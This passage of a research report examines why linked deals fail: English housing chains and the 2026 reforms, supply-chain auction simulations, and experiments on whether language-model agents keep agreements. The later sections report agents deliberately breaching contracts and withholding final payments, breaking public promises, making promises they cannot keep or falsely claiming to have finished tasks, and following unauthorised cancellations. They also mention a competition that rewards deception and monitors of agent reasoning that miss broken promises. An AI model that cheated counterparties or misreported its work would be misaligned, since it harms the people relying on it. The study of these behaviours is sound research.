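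The surveys suggest a smaller share. Many sales may have no chain, for example when a first-time buyer buys an empty flat, and some households probably find a replacement buyer before the rest of the chain gives up. But people see only their own part of the chain. If Ann pulls out of buying Bill's house and Bill then pulls out of buying Carol's, Carol may report only that her buyer changed his mind. UNOS, by contrast, could see every link, and in its early records 53% of declined kidney offers failed only because another match had failed.

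### Paying to keep a chain alive

A chain can survive the loss of a buyer if someone else supplies the money. A bridging loan, for example, lets a household buy its next home before selling the old one. If Bill drops out, Carol could borrow the £300,000 she was expecting from him, secured on property, and still buy Dan's house. If the interest rate were 1% a month, she would pay £3,000 a month in interest, plus fees.

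Since the move is worth £15,000 to her, it is worth her waiting up to about five months for a new sale to complete. Completion takes about four months after an accepted offer, so she would have only one month to find a buyer. Dan gains £12,000 if the move goes ahead and could cut his price by £6,000, which would give her two more months.

Alternatively, Carol could sell to a company such as Quick Move Now or House Buyer Bureau, which needs neither a mortgage nor a sale of its own. Such companies usually pay less than the market price in return for speed and certainty. Carol would lose money if the discount exceeded 5%, or £15,000. If Dan contributed his entire gain, they could accept a discount of up to 9%. Both companies publish figures on failed sales, and both gain customers when sellers worry about losing a buyer.

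These remedies work best when only a few chains break. When prices fall nationwide, many sellers need bridging loans at once, lenders worry about the value of the homes securing those loans, and cash buyers lower their offers.

Households can avoid a chain by selling first and renting, or by buying first and owning two homes for a while. The better choice depends partly on what other households do. If most sell first, the market has many sellers and few buyers, so homes take longer to sell and buying first becomes riskier. If most buy first, homes sell quickly and buying first becomes safer. Either pattern can therefore sustain itself, even if most households would prefer the other. AI agents that all gave the same advice could quickly push a market from one pattern to the other, though there is no evidence that this has happened.

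### The reforms of June 2026

On 19 June 2026 the government published plans to make sellers prepare a "sales pack" before advertising a home. The pack would include legal searches, a report on the home's condition, any leasehold costs and the status of the chain. A later reform would require buyers and sellers to sign binding conditional contracts much sooner than they do now, for example once a seller accepts an offer. Anyone who then withdrew without a valid reason would pay a penalty.

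Information about the chain could help buyers choose a house, as failure rates helped Dickerson and colleagues' software choose kidney matches. Given two similar houses, a buyer or a buyer's AI agent could choose the one with the shorter chain. Sellers in long chains might then receive fewer offers, much as the software passed over some highly sensitised patients.

The contracts address withdrawals for gain, but their effect depends on penalties that the government has not yet set. The most popular proposal in its consultation was a percentage of the sale price or of the transaction costs. If Bill could save £5,000 by withdrawing from the purchase of Carol's £300,000 house, a penalty of 1% of the price, or £3,000, would not stop him, but 2% would. If he could save £20,000, the penalty would have to be nearly 7%. To make him take into account the full £27,000 that Carol and Dan stand to lose,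 it would have to be 9%, close to the 10% deposit that buyers already risk after exchange.

The *Home buying and selling reform roadmap* also treats the collapse of a chain as a legitimate reason to withdraw. If Ann withdraws, Bill can stop buying Carol's house without paying a penalty for a failure he did not cause. But Carol and Dan then receive no compensation unless Ann's penalty covers their losses and somebody passes the money on. The exemption also gives people a new reason to wait. If Carol wants to withdraw but expects Bill to do so soon, she can wait for him to break the chain and then withdraw without penalty.

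Earlier commitment was favoured in 72% of all consultation responses and 81% of those from individuals. Conveyancers, the lawyers who handle house sales, backed it by only 45% to 38%. Opponents worried about people committing before the legal checks, penalties for legitimate withdrawals, and complications in chains. The government has promised not to enforce the contracts until sales packs are well established.

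### Will failures halve?

The government said in its October 2025 press release *Families to save hundreds of pounds in major homebuying overhaul* that binding contracts would help halve the number of failed sales. The June 2026 announcement repeated the forecast but also credited sales packs and digital tools. Neither document explains the calculation. Which?'s *Home buying and selling changes* reports the forecast as a fall in failed sales from one in three to roughly one in seven, a 57% cut.

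The forecast predates the decisions that most affect it. The government plans to work out the penalties in 2027 and 2028, and has promised to fully assess the sales packs' costs and benefits before it legislates. It also says the reforms will save first-time buyers an average of £650, but that figure includes savings from fewer failed sales, so it is not independent evidence for the forecast.

A rough check against Santander's survey suggests that the reforms could halve failed sales, but only if they worked very well. Sales packs might prevent failures caused by surveys and leasehold problems, and contracts might prevent those caused by higher offers and sellers' unexplained withdrawals. These causes make up 40% of the reasons respondents gave, or 51% if sales that took too long are included. To halve failures directly, the reforms would have to prevent almost all of these cases. They could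 prevent fewer if each prevented failure also saved other sales in the same chain.

Home Information Packs were an earlier attempt to give buyers information upfront. According to the government, critics complained that the packs raised costs, used jargon and left out what buyers needed. Respondents to the recent consultation feared that information in the new packs would go out of date, and that lenders or buyers would not trust it. If buyers then commission their own surveys, the new packs will add a cost without preventing late surprises.

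### What the present government has kept

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, and his government appears to be keeping the reforms. In October, HM Treasury's *Government slashes red tape and tariffs to give businesses breathing space* (2026) listed a simpler home-buying process among its plans and estimated that this would save businesses £116 million a year. The announcement does not mention binding contracts, but Loc (2026) reports in *Government plans £116m property transaction cost savings* that ministers remain committed to both them and mandatory upfront information.

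The government has gone further on estate agents than its June plan, which included a voluntary code of practice and a consultation on qualifications. In *Improving housing availability and affordability*, the housing minister, Pennycook (2026), announced legislation for a regulator that could take away an estate agent's licence. His statement covers several housing measures, but not sales packs or binding contracts. Those still depend on future legislation, so there are no results from them yet.

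### Scotland as a test case

Scotland already has versions of both reforms. Sellers provide a home report, which includes a survey and a valuation, and solicitors agree the terms of a sale in letters known as missives. Either side can withdraw until the solicitors have settled all the terms, so Santander oversimplifies when it describes Scottish offers as legally binding. The solicitors often reach agreement well before completion, but it can still take weeks.

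Ministers said in a statement published by UK Parliament that upfront information and more binding contracts were already producing fewer failures in Scotland, but they gave no figures. TwentyCi collects Scottish data, though Mortgage Solutions' *Fall-through rates decline but London completions wobble* (2026) reports only that Scotland's fall-through rate fell by 6.3% over a year, which does not show whether it is higher or lower than England's.

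Even if Scotland's failure rate were much lower than England's, the cause would be uncertain. Prices, competition among buyers and the length of chains may also differ, and it would be hard to separate the effect of home reports from that of contracts becoming binding earlier in the sale. A better test would compare Scottish failure rates before and after December 2008, when home reports became compulsory. Binding missives are much older, so a sudden drop then would suggest that the information in the reports was responsible, although the financial crisis at the time would complicate the comparison.

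Making contracts binding earlier could also move a risk instead of removing it. A Scottish household can commit to buying a home before anyone has committed to buying its old one, and may then need a bridging loan. Simultaneous exchange protects English households from this problem. If England makes each sale binding when the seller accepts an offer, chains will become binding one link at a time, and households will have to rely on the exemption for collapsed chains instead.

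### How closely agent markets would resemble this

The most common reason for failure in Santander's survey, a higher offer from another buyer, is also the one most likely to carry over to AI agents. Sellers already drop buyers for higher offers, even when they or an estate agent have to find those offers. An AI agent could search all day at almost no cost, so higher offers would probably be more frequent.

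AI agents would also represent each party separately. Like his solicitor, Bill's agent would work for him and have no duty to Dan. The professionals involved also share information poorly. Loc reports that the data company Landmark found they spend about a third of their working day chasing updates and dealing with other delays. Agents could exchange updates instantly, but Bill's agent would still have a reason to hide that he was looking at other houses.

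Much of the delay comes from mortgages, surveys and legal searches that have no equivalent in many commercial deals. Two firms' agents could agree to buy computing power and storage within seconds, but speed would not prevent every failure. A survey that finds subsidence stops the sale whether it happens on the second day or in the second month, although people will have spent less if it happens earlier.

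Quick Move Now attributes 36% of its failed sales in 2025 to buyers who changed their minds. It is less clear whether this cause would carry over to AI agents. An agent would not have second thoughts about moving house, but its principal might, and could order it to withdraw. A firm could do the same if its managers changed their plans.

English chains offer no direct evidence on agents so far. The government wants AI to help conveyancers sort documents and extract data while people still make the decisions, so this software would not be an agent as this report uses the term. If agents took over the final exchange, they could do in seconds what solicitors now do by phone. The threat of losing a licence makes the solicitors' calls trustworthy, and agents would need a replacement for that threat because software isn't licensed.

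## Simulations with programmed negotiators

Kidney exchanges and housing chains show how linked deals fail when people make the decisions. Since the 1990s, researchers have also studied linked deals in simulations, mostly with programmed negotiators. Because the researchers set what each deal is worth to each party, they can calculate exactly how much better the group could have done, which nobody can do for an English housing chain.

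### A market that builds supply chains

A manufacturer often has to buy parts before it knows whether it can sell what it makes from them. In *Decentralized Supply Chain Formation*, Walsh and Wellman (2003) simulated a market of such producers. Each needs a fixed set of inputs, can make nothing if any are missing, and knows only its own costs and the prices of the goods it trades.

This example substitutes car parts for the numbered goods in one of the test networks. An assembler needs a gearbox and a metal casing. Two firms can make the gearbox, and the cheaper one needs a casing too. There is only one casing, so if the cheaper firm gets it, the assembler can't build the car. The assembler therefore has to buy the gearbox from the more expensive firm. Contract Net, the most widely studied method for assigning tasks among software agents, accepts the best bid at each stage without looking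 ahead, so it would choose the cheaper firm and fail.

Walsh and Wellman run a separate auction for each good, all at the same time. A producer asks a price for its output that covers its own costs and the current prices of its inputs. It first offers zero for each input, and raises an offer by a small step only when it is winning the sale of its output but losing that input. Offers can never go down. When nobody wants to change an offer, the auctions close and the deals are final.

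In the car example, two firms want the casing, so its price rises. The cheaper gearbox firm has to raise its own price and eventually loses the sale to its rival. The bidding has produced the right chain, but the losing firm is still the top bidder for another part. It must pay $1 for a part it can't use, and the $1 the maker spent producing that part is wasted.

The remedy is a round of cancellations before anyone delivers. A producer that has failed to sell its output may cancel its purchases. Its suppliers have then lost a sale, so they may cancel their own purchases, and so on up the chain. This deliberate cascade saves money because it stops firms from making parts that nobody will use.

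Walsh and Wellman tested six networks with random costs, using at least 100 cases of each type. The results depended heavily on whether there were prices at which everyone's most profitable choice was compatible with everyone else's. Sometimes no such prices exist even though the chain is worth building. For example, suppose the customer will pay at most $9 for the car. The casing has to be expensive enough to keep the cheaper gearbox firm out, but then the assembler needs at least $10 for the car.

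| Network | Do such prices exist? | Share of best possible gain, no cancellation | Share with cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Yes | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Many consumers | Yes | 12% | 99.6% |
| Two consumers | Yes | 73% | 99% |
| Two consumers | No | 27% | 69% |
| Unbalanced | No | A loss of 20 times the best possible gain | 0% |

Where suitable prices existed, the market with cancellation reached the best possible result in at least 97% of cases in every network. Without cancellation, it did so in only 17% of cases in the network with many consumers, where producers as a group lost money. Where suitable prices did not exist, cancellation prevented losses but often left no chain in place. In two of the networks, no chain remained in any of the 200 cases, although a worthwhile one was always available. The loss of 20 times the possible gain may partly reflect how small the possible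 gain was in those cases.

Producers can get stuck because they need several inputs at once. If no producer needs more than one, a rule that makes them bid more patiently guarantees that none gets stuck. A single auction for the whole chain would also solve the problem, by giving each producer either all its inputs and a buyer, or nothing. But someone would need authority over the entire chain, and Walsh and Wellman note that the calculation can become infeasible when the chain is large.

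These results probably overstate the benefits of cancellation. The bidders all followed the same simple rule, and none left a good contract for a better one the way Bill did. Walsh and Wellman expected that a right to cancel would make real bidders more aggressive, and they did not settle how to limit its use to stuck producers. Sellers who lost a sale also lost no money, since they could cancel their own purchases in turn, whereas Carol could not cancel her surveyor's bill.

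### Withdrawal penalties over many contracts

Walsh and Wellman suggested adding penalties for cancellation, which Andersson and Sandholm had already simulated in *Leveled commitment contracting among myopic individually rational agents* (1998). The simulations tested sequences of contracts, while Sandholm and Lesser's proofs about such penalties cover a single contract. The agents traded tasks, looked only at the immediate gain from each deal, and could leave an earlier contract by paying the other side. The final division of tasks was significantly better than under fully binding contracts of the same type. The choice of penalty scheme made only a minor difference.

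Some of these schemes could trap agents in an endless loop of leaving and remaking contracts, as Sandholm and Lesser had foreseen. Andersson and Sandholm found that penalties that grow with time prevent such loops if the whole negotiation uses one clock, but local clocks cannot guarantee this.

Suppose the penalty for withdrawing from a contract rises by $1 a round and no withdrawal ever gains an agent more than $20. If each contract has its own clock, which starts when the contract is signed, an agent that leaves a two-round-old contract pays $2 whether it leaves in round 3 or round 3,000, so the agents can keep swapping recent contracts forever. If all contracts share a clock that starts in the first round, every contract costs at least $20 to leave after round 20, even one just signed, and the withdrawals stop. In a housing chain, a penalty would work like a shared clock if it rose as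 a common moving day approached, but not if it rose from the date of each offer.

A later paper, *Leveled commitment contracts with myopic and strategic agents* (2000), varied the agents as well as the penalties. Agents pursued either their own gain or the group's, and some looked ahead while others did not. In every setting, the best penalties were low but above zero, and they beat both binding contracts and free withdrawal. When penalties were low, short-sighted selfish agents reached better results for the group than short-sighted cooperative ones, and reached them sooner. The choice of penalty mattered less for agents that looked ahead.

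An and Lesser then let the parties set the penalty themselves. Each simulated market had 2 to 20 buyers with one task each to place, and 2 to 20 sellers who could do such tasks more cheaply. They measured the total cost of the tasks as a multiple of the lowest possible cost, so lower figures are better.

| How the penalty was set | Short-sighted agents | Agents that looked ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed by the buyer along with the price | 2.16 | 3.11 |
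| No penalty | 3.84 | 3.84 |
| Fixed at 10 | 2.62 | 3.57 |
| Fixed at 20 | 2.53 | 3.57 |
| Fixed at 40 | 2.65 | 3.63 |
| 30% of the price | 2.54 | 3.55 |

Penalties set by the parties cut costs by 12% to 15% compared with the best alternative in the table. Free withdrawal was the worst option throughout, and agents withdrew four times as often as with a penalty of 10. Agents that looked ahead generally made the group worse off, because sellers turned down acceptable offers in the hope of better ones. Short-sighted agents made 27% more contracts.

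The method An and Lesser call negotiation involved little bargaining. The buyer named a price and a penalty, and the seller could only accept or refuse. Short-sighted sellers ignored the penalty in a new offer. Short-sighted buyers followed a rule that attached a high penalty to a low price, so sellers had to pay a lot to abandon a low-priced contract. That rule, more than any bargaining, may explain why short-sighted agents had lower costs.

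None of these penalty experiments had a chain like Bill's. In An and Lesser's markets, a buyer whose seller withdrew could always do the task itself at a higher cost. Walsh and Wellman similarly point out that in Sandholm's earlier model of task trading, no agent needs another's task finished before doing its own. In such markets, one withdrawal can make another attractive, but it can't make another contract impossible to perform. The finding that low penalties work best may therefore not hold when much of the loss falls on somebody like Dan, who has no contract with the party that withdraws.

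### A league of simulated factories

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, in which researchers enter programs that bargain with one another, has run since 2010. In 2019 it added a Supply Chain Management League (SCML). *Supply Chain Management World* (Mohammad, Areyan Viqueira and colleagues, 2019) describes the league's design. Each agent runs a factory that turns one product into the next in a chain. In the league's fuller version, an agent can bargain with several suppliers and several customers at once over price, quantity and delivery day. It therefore has to decide how much to sell while it is still finding out how much it can buy.

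Suppose an agent has no stock and agrees to sell ten units, but secures inputs for only seven. *Supply Chain Management League (Standard)* (Mohammed, Greenwald and colleagues, 2025) sets the penalty for failing to deliver as a fraction of the product's recent market price, multiplied by the number of missing units. If the market price is $20 and the fraction is a half, the agent pays $30 for the three missing units.

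| | Sells 7, buys 7 | Sells 10, buys 7 | Sells 10, buys 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $140 | $140 | $200 |
| Inputs | −$70 | −$70 | −$100 |
| Processing | −$14 | −$14 | −$20 |
| Shortfall penalty | $0 | −$30 | $0 |
| Profit | $56 | $26 | $80 |

By promising the extra three units, the agent gains $24 if it finds all three inputs and loses $30 if it doesn't, so the promise is worth making only if the chance of finding them is above about 56%. An agent that bought ten inputs and sold only seven units would instead pay to store the three leftover inputs.

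Under the 2025 rules the simulator honours every contract, so the customer still gets all ten units. The penalty represents what the seller would have had to do to find the missing goods. One factory's shortfall can't leave the next one short, so this version of the league can't measure cascades.

Earlier versions let failures spread further. *Supply Chain Management League (std-collusion)* (Mohammed, Areyan Viqueira and colleagues, 2023) sets out rules under which a seller three units short out of ten appeared on a public list with a breach level of 0.3. The seller also had to buy the missing units on an emergency market at more than the usual price. At $26 each, the three units would cost $78 and bring in $60. A seller that couldn't pay went bankrupt immediately, as did a buyer without enough money.

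The simulator then closed the bankrupt factory, sold its stock cheaply and used the cash to honour its future contracts as far as possible. If the cash ran out, its trading partners received less than they were due. According to SCML's software documentation, a 2020 version immediately notified partners how much of each contract would still go through and what compensation they had received. This probably made it easier for them to find replacements before the delivery date, whereas Carol gets no such notice when Bill's agent stops answering.

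| Version | Can an agent leave a deal? | What happens if a seller falls short? | Can the failure reach its partners? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 2019 design | Yes, by refusing to honour the contract | The parties may get a chance to renegotiate, and insurance is available | Yes |
| 2023 rules | Yes, without penalty until both sides sign | The seller buys the missing units at a high price or goes bankrupt | Yes, through bankruptcy |
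| 2025 rules | No, agreements bind automatically | The seller pays a penalty | No |

The organisers made these changes to simplify the game, which is reasonable for a contest about bargaining, but the changes also removed most of what would make the league useful for studying coordination failures. The organisers' report on the 2025 competition gives scores but no rates of shortfall or bankruptcy.

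### Caution and foresight in the 2025 competition

That report, by Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026), in *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*, covers 42 teams across the supply-chain league and a separate league for linked deals made one after another. In the supply-chain league, it attributes success more to simple rules and caution about costs than to elaborate attempts to predict opponents. AS0, which won the fuller version, rejected sales below its expected production and storage costs.

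The evidence that caution helps is weaker in the simpler version, where goods perish daily and an agent only buys or only sells. Three agents tied for first place, with scores from 1.0892 to 1.0896. One put avoiding losses ahead of seeking profit, another estimated the state of the market and adjusted its demands, and the third offered its partners a fair share of the gains to reach agreement quickly. The previous year's winner, CautiousOneShotAgent, scored 1.0915. Because the gaps are so small, caution looks like one of several strategies that work about equally well.

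In the other league, one agent negotiates with several others in turn, and its reward depends on the combination of deals. For example, a buyer might want ten units. If the first seller offers six, an agent that ignores future deals treats six as its final total and pushes for more. An agent that expects to get four from the next seller can accept, but it will have only six if that negotiation fails. Bill's agent takes a similar risk if it commits to Carol's house before selling his flat.

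Planning ahead is hard because the number of combined results grows exponentially with the number of negotiations. If each negotiation can end in one of ten deals or no deal, three negotiations have 1,331 combined results and ten have about 26 billion. Aydoğan and colleagues report that several teams' agents ran into memory problems for this reason. The teams coped by considering only a sample of the possibilities, looking only a few steps ahead, or training an agent by trial and error.

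Two agents, RUFL and SAC Agent, tied for first place. RUFL estimated the likely value of later deals by searching a limited tree of possible outcomes. SAC Agent ignored later deals and used a trained model to decide how quickly to concede.

| Agent | Treatment of future deals | Score when making several linked deals | Score when making one deal | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUFL | Estimated them | 0.714 | 0.084 | 0.399 |
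| SAC Agent | Ignored them | 0.733 | 0.064 | 0.399 |
| UFunAtAgent | Ignored them | 0.686 | 0.078 | 0.382 |

Aydoğan and colleagues argue that ignoring future deals limits an agent's performance. The scores give this little support, since SAC Agent beat RUFL in the role where future deals matter and did worse in the role where they don't. The two agents also bargained differently, though, so the differences in score may have other causes. SAC Agent may also have learned in training how fast to concede when more deals were coming, without predicting them. Still, an agent apparently doesn't need an explicit forecast to do well in this game.

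### Profit and the health of the market

The league ranks agents by profit, so an agent can score higher by causing a coordination failure that costs others more than it gains. For example, if the agent that had inputs for seven units has a 50% chance of finding three more, it would earn $53 on average by promising ten units and $56 by promising seven, so it promises seven. If a customer with no other supplier would have made $15 on each extra unit, this choice saves the agent $3 and costs the customer $45.

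Mohammad and colleagues measured activity across the whole market by the total value of all contracts that agents carried out, which they called business size. They used this measure to design the 2019 league, adjusting the rules to avoid a market in which nobody completed any trade. They also entered their own factory agent, designed to trade readily, so that the others would have enough opportunities. The league therefore can't show how often trade would break down in a market of independently built agents without these interventions.

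Competitors also knew much more than a commercial agent would. The rules gave them the profit formula, the range of possible costs and penalties, and the structure of the supply chain, and they could study the code of earlier entries. A strategy that works under those conditions may fail when an agent must interpret a clause or predict whether its principal will change its mind. At least until recently, there was little commercial experience to check the simulations against. Xu, Mak and Brintrup (2021), in *Will bots take over the supply chain?*, found that industry had been slow to adopt supply-chain agents, partly because firms did not trust the technology.

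Mohammed, Greenwald and colleagues (2026) report in *Supply Chain Management League (OneShot)* that the supply-chain league again has two tracks in 2026. Aydoğan and colleagues announced a new two-agent task for the league that tested linked deals in 2025. The task rewards agents both for the agreement they reach and for deceiving their opponent. Skill at deception would also help Bill's agent convince Carol's agent that a cheaper house exists when it doesn't.

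## Experiments on whether language-model agents keep agreements

Under the supply-chain league's 2025 rules, no program could break a contract, because the simulator carried out every agreement automatically. Other researchers have let language-model agents break agreements. Most of these experiments involve a single agreement between two parties, so they measure how reliably agents keep that agreement, but not how far the effects of breaking it would spread to other contracts.

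### Reaching agreement

Two agents rarely fail to agree when a deal would benefit both. In Liang and Xu's experiment, a buyer who knew the likely demand for a product bargained over quantity and payment with a seller who did not. The models agreed 98.9% of the time and earned 95.4% of the combined profit that the best possible contracts would have produced. They took 2.98 rounds of offers on average, compared with 1.25 for the ideal bargainers of economic theory.

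The strongest models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max) took longer than the weakest (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-14B) but reached better contracts, securing 98.9% of the possible profit compared with 91.0%. An extra round matters little if it takes seconds, but it matters more if a person has to approve each offer while the chain waits.

The experiment made agreement fairly easy. Neither side had anyone else to trade with, so both earned nothing if the talks failed. This also meant that no buyer could find a cheaper seller, as Bill did. The experiment ended once the two sides agreed, so no agent had to deliver or pay.

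Agreement is less certain when more parties have to consent. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five agents negotiated projects that needed four votes, while one of the five secretly tried to prevent any deal. Whenever it voted no, all the others had to accept. Agreement rates ranged from 41.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 99.5% for GPT-5.4 Mini with step-by-step reasoning off. In 68% of that GPT-5.4 Mini setup's agreements, though, a party accepted less than its own minimum. The agents also rated how far they trusted one another, and they identified the saboteur within a few games. The ratings raised agreement by up to 23 percentage points, but only when the researchers told the agents how to use them.

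In at least one experiment, people carried out the deals their agents made. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings in December 2025. Each agent had $100 to spend and closed deals without consulting the employee it represented. The agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

The agents had no chance to break these deals. Anthropic had promised the employees who volunteered that the exchanges would go ahead. It handled payment by adjusting each person's gift card for what they had bought and sold, and the employees met to hand over the goods. An employee who broke a deal would also have had to explain it to a colleague they might see every day. Anthropic describes only deals between two people, none of which depended on another deal.

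Project Deal gives some idea of when a principal might want to withdraw. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned, which in an ordinary market would be a good reason to cancel. But in trial runs of the same market, people whose agents used a weaker model got worse prices and rated their deals as just as fair, and principals who don't notice that a deal is bad won't try to withdraw from it.

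### A catering contract from start to finish

Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, had agents carry out a contract as well as negotiate it. In their test, ContractSim, a customer and a caterer agree in plain language on prices and deliveries of pizza, pasta and soup. During the 11-week contract, the customer pays in odd-numbered weeks and the caterer delivers in even-numbered ones.

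In the most uncertain versions, mozzarella is equally likely to cost $1 or $3 in any delivery week, between half and all of an ingredient order arrives, and up to two units of each ingredient spoil. Only the caterer sees these problems, and the two sides cannot talk again after signing.

Sajja and colleagues paired Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol in every combination, and the agents agreed in 159 of 162 negotiations. With little or no uncertainty, every pairing produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. Under high uncertainty, seven of the nine pairings did so when the dishes were worth more and the caterer started with more money, but only three did so when those conditions didn't hold. A simple program that opened with high demands and gradually lowered them reached better contracts than the models.

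A contract can allow for bad weeks, for example by letting the caterer make up a missed delivery later, send other dishes of equal value, or accept a lower payment. No pair of agents included such a clause unless the researchers suggested it. The agents added clauses after the suggestion, but these barely improved the caterer's chance of meeting the contract. In about 23% of the original contracts, that chance was below 95%.

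To study separately whether models keep contracts, Sajja and colleagues wrote 180 contracts themselves. They paired each model with a program that kept the contract until the model broke it. The models' only instruction was to maximise their own results. The table shows how often each model broke the contract first and breaks down the breaches by cause.

| Role and model | Games with a breach | Deliberate | Planning failure | Misread the contract |
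|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Customer, Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| Customer, GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| Caterer, Claude Opus 5 | 42% | 89% | 9% | 1% |
| Caterer, Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16% | 28% | 66% | 7% |
| Caterer, GPT-5.6 Sol | 29% | 50% | 32% | 18% |

The causes of the breaches are less certain than the breach rates. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, assigned the causes in a single pass through the agents' reasoning and records. It left out 63 of the 162 breaches GPT-5.6 Sol committed as a customer because they came without usable reasoning.

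Bad luck explains few of the breaches. A program designed to keep the contract whenever possible broke it in only 2.8% of its games as caterer. The models also broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones.

As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol usually kept the contract until the final payment, which it withheld. That payment was due in week 11, after the last delivery, when the caterer had nothing left to withhold in return. Requiring payment before the last delivery would instead tempt the caterer to keep the money and not deliver. The same problem prevents any exchange of messages between strangers from being perfectly fair.

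Withholding a payment does not by itself make the group worse off, because the customer gains what the caterer loses. It can become a coordination failure if the caterer needed the money to pay its own supplier, or if caterers come to expect non-payment and turn down contracts that would have benefited both sides.

Caterers broke contracts for more varied reasons. In one game, Claude Opus 5 delivered on schedule at first, then stopped because the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients. A penalty would change that calculation. It would help much less with Gemini 3.6 Flash, which broke the contract deliberately in about 4% of its games as caterer and through poor planning in about 11%. Gemini needed to keep more ingredients in stock or have a contract that allowed late deliveries.

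Sajja and colleagues then told the models not to break the contract first, or told them that they would deal with the same partner again. Breach rates fell from 16–90% to 2.8–13.1%. The prospect of future dealings was only a sentence in the prompt, and no model actually lost future business.

Agents did worse when they were honest. With both additions, customers lost most of what they had gained by cheating, and their results fell towards those of the contract-keeping program. Caterers did substantially worse than that program, probably because they were also less skilled at managing ingredients. A principal who cares only about profit therefore has a reason to leave out such an instruction, and the other side usually can't see whether it is there. Sajja and colleagues conclude that reliable contracting will need real external incentives.

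### Public promises with no penalty

An earlier experiment suggests that models also break promises when no contract exists. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave each of nine models an announcement it had supposedly made to a group, along with the other players' announcements. Each model then chose an action in private. The game had only one round, so a model's choice could not affect its reputation in later rounds.

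In one of the six games, players contribute to a shared fund. In the three-player version, each player starts with five tokens and announces how many it will contribute. The fund grows by half and the players share it equally. If a player keeps back one promised token, it gains half a token and the other two each lose half a token, so the group loses half a token overall.

Across all six games, the models departed from their announcements 56.6% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash did so most often, at 68.2%, and a small Qwen3 model least often, at 29.4%. GPT-5 did so 63.9% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 56.6% of the time. The other models tested were GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 3.3 70B and a larger Qwen3 model.

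These figures count every departure, including harmless and generous ones. For example, a player who promised to do a chore can back out harmlessly if someone else will also do it. The experiment therefore separates departures by their effects.

| Effect of breaking the promise | How often models did it when they could |
|---|---|
| The agent gains and the group does not lose | 72.9% |
| The agent gains and the group loses | 38.4% |
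| The agent does not gain but the group does | 27.7% |
| Neither gains | 19.3% |

The models broke promises for gain about half as often when doing so would hurt the group as when it would not. This may reflect some restraint, but the two kinds of opportunity mostly arose in different games, so differences between the games may explain part of the gap. Group size made almost no difference. Shi and colleagues did not test penalties or instructions to keep promises, so their results don't show whether the remedies that worked in ContractSim would work in these games.

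The researchers also chose the announcements, and a model might be more likely to keep a promise it made itself. Shi and colleagues think models would probably break their own promises too, but the experiment doesn't test this.

A second model, GPT-5.1, examined the explanations for 20,428 broken promises. In most of them, the model either ignored its announcement or showed little sign of recognising that it was breaking its promise. This seems to conflict with ContractSim, where most breaches looked deliberate. One possible reason is that ContractSim's agents reasoned at length about a written contract, while Shi and colleagues asked for a brief explanation. A safeguard that searches an agent's reasoning for mentions of deception could miss many broken promises.

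### Promises an agent cannot keep

In an English housing chain, Bill's solicitor promises to exchange contracts if asked by 4 pm. A language-model agent could make the same promise even though it can act only when somebody sends it a message. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls this an empty commitment. Unlike the promise Bill breaks by withdrawing, the agent's promise is impossible to keep from the start, so anyone who knows the agent's tools can detect it at once.

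Tang and colleagues tested four small open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters (Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 14B) on 293 requests, such as one for a reminder to pay the rent the next morning. When the models had no tools and no information about when they would run, 37.2% of their replies contained an empty promise and another 8.7% claimed to have done something they had not done, for a combined failure rate of 45.9%. Human checks showed that the automatic scoring overcounted these failures, but the true rate was still at least 31.5%.

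OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of cases and never falsely reported finishing a task, although it also did the scoring. It usually replied that it could not help.

Giving the small models a scheduling tool reduced their failure rate to 14.8%, but they sometimes promised a reminder without setting one. The researchers compared three remedies. The first column of figures shows the failure rate with no tools.

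| Remedy | No tools | With a scheduler | Extra refusals of possible tasks, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | – |
| Tell the model when it runs and what it can do | 25.0% | 14.7% | 1.9 points |
| Also order it to use the right tool or decline | 5.3% | 10.4% | 8.8 points |
| Check each reply and have the model rewrite bad ones | 3.4% | 2.3% | 0.8 points |

Checking replies worked best, but it did so by replacing false promises with honest refusals, not by making the models set more reminders. The refusals would still help Carol, who could look for another buyer as soon as Bill's agent said it couldn't do what she needed.

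A check on an agent's tools cannot catch every kind of incapacity. ContractSim's caterers could have met most of their contracts when the game began, but some ran short later. They would have passed the check, so they needed spare stock or a clause for bad weeks.

### Losing track of what was agreed

An agent may also fail because it is wrong about whether its promise still stands. Suppose Dan's agent tells Bill's agent that Carol no longer wants to sell. Only Carol, or somebody she has authorised, can release Bill from his promise to her, so Bill's agent should check with her before doing anything else.

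Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested whether assistants keep their promises in a simulated office chat. In a typical case, Alice asks an assistant to book a room once a meeting's agenda is final, and the assistant promises to do so. When a colleague of the same rank told the assistant not to book it, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83%. Some of these failures had another cause, since GPT-6.1 Sol also failed to act in 17% of runs when nobody had cancelled anything, partly because one of the tasks lacked necessary information.

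The smaller Qwen3.5-9B tended to make the opposite mistake. It carried out the promise in 69% of the runs in which Alice herself had cancelled the request. It typically acknowledged the cancellation and then acted anyway when the agenda was ready. In other runs, Alice cancelled and a colleague then told the assistant to go ahead. Five of the six models obeyed the colleague in at least 67% of these runs, while the sixth, GPT-6.1 Sol, did so in 8%.

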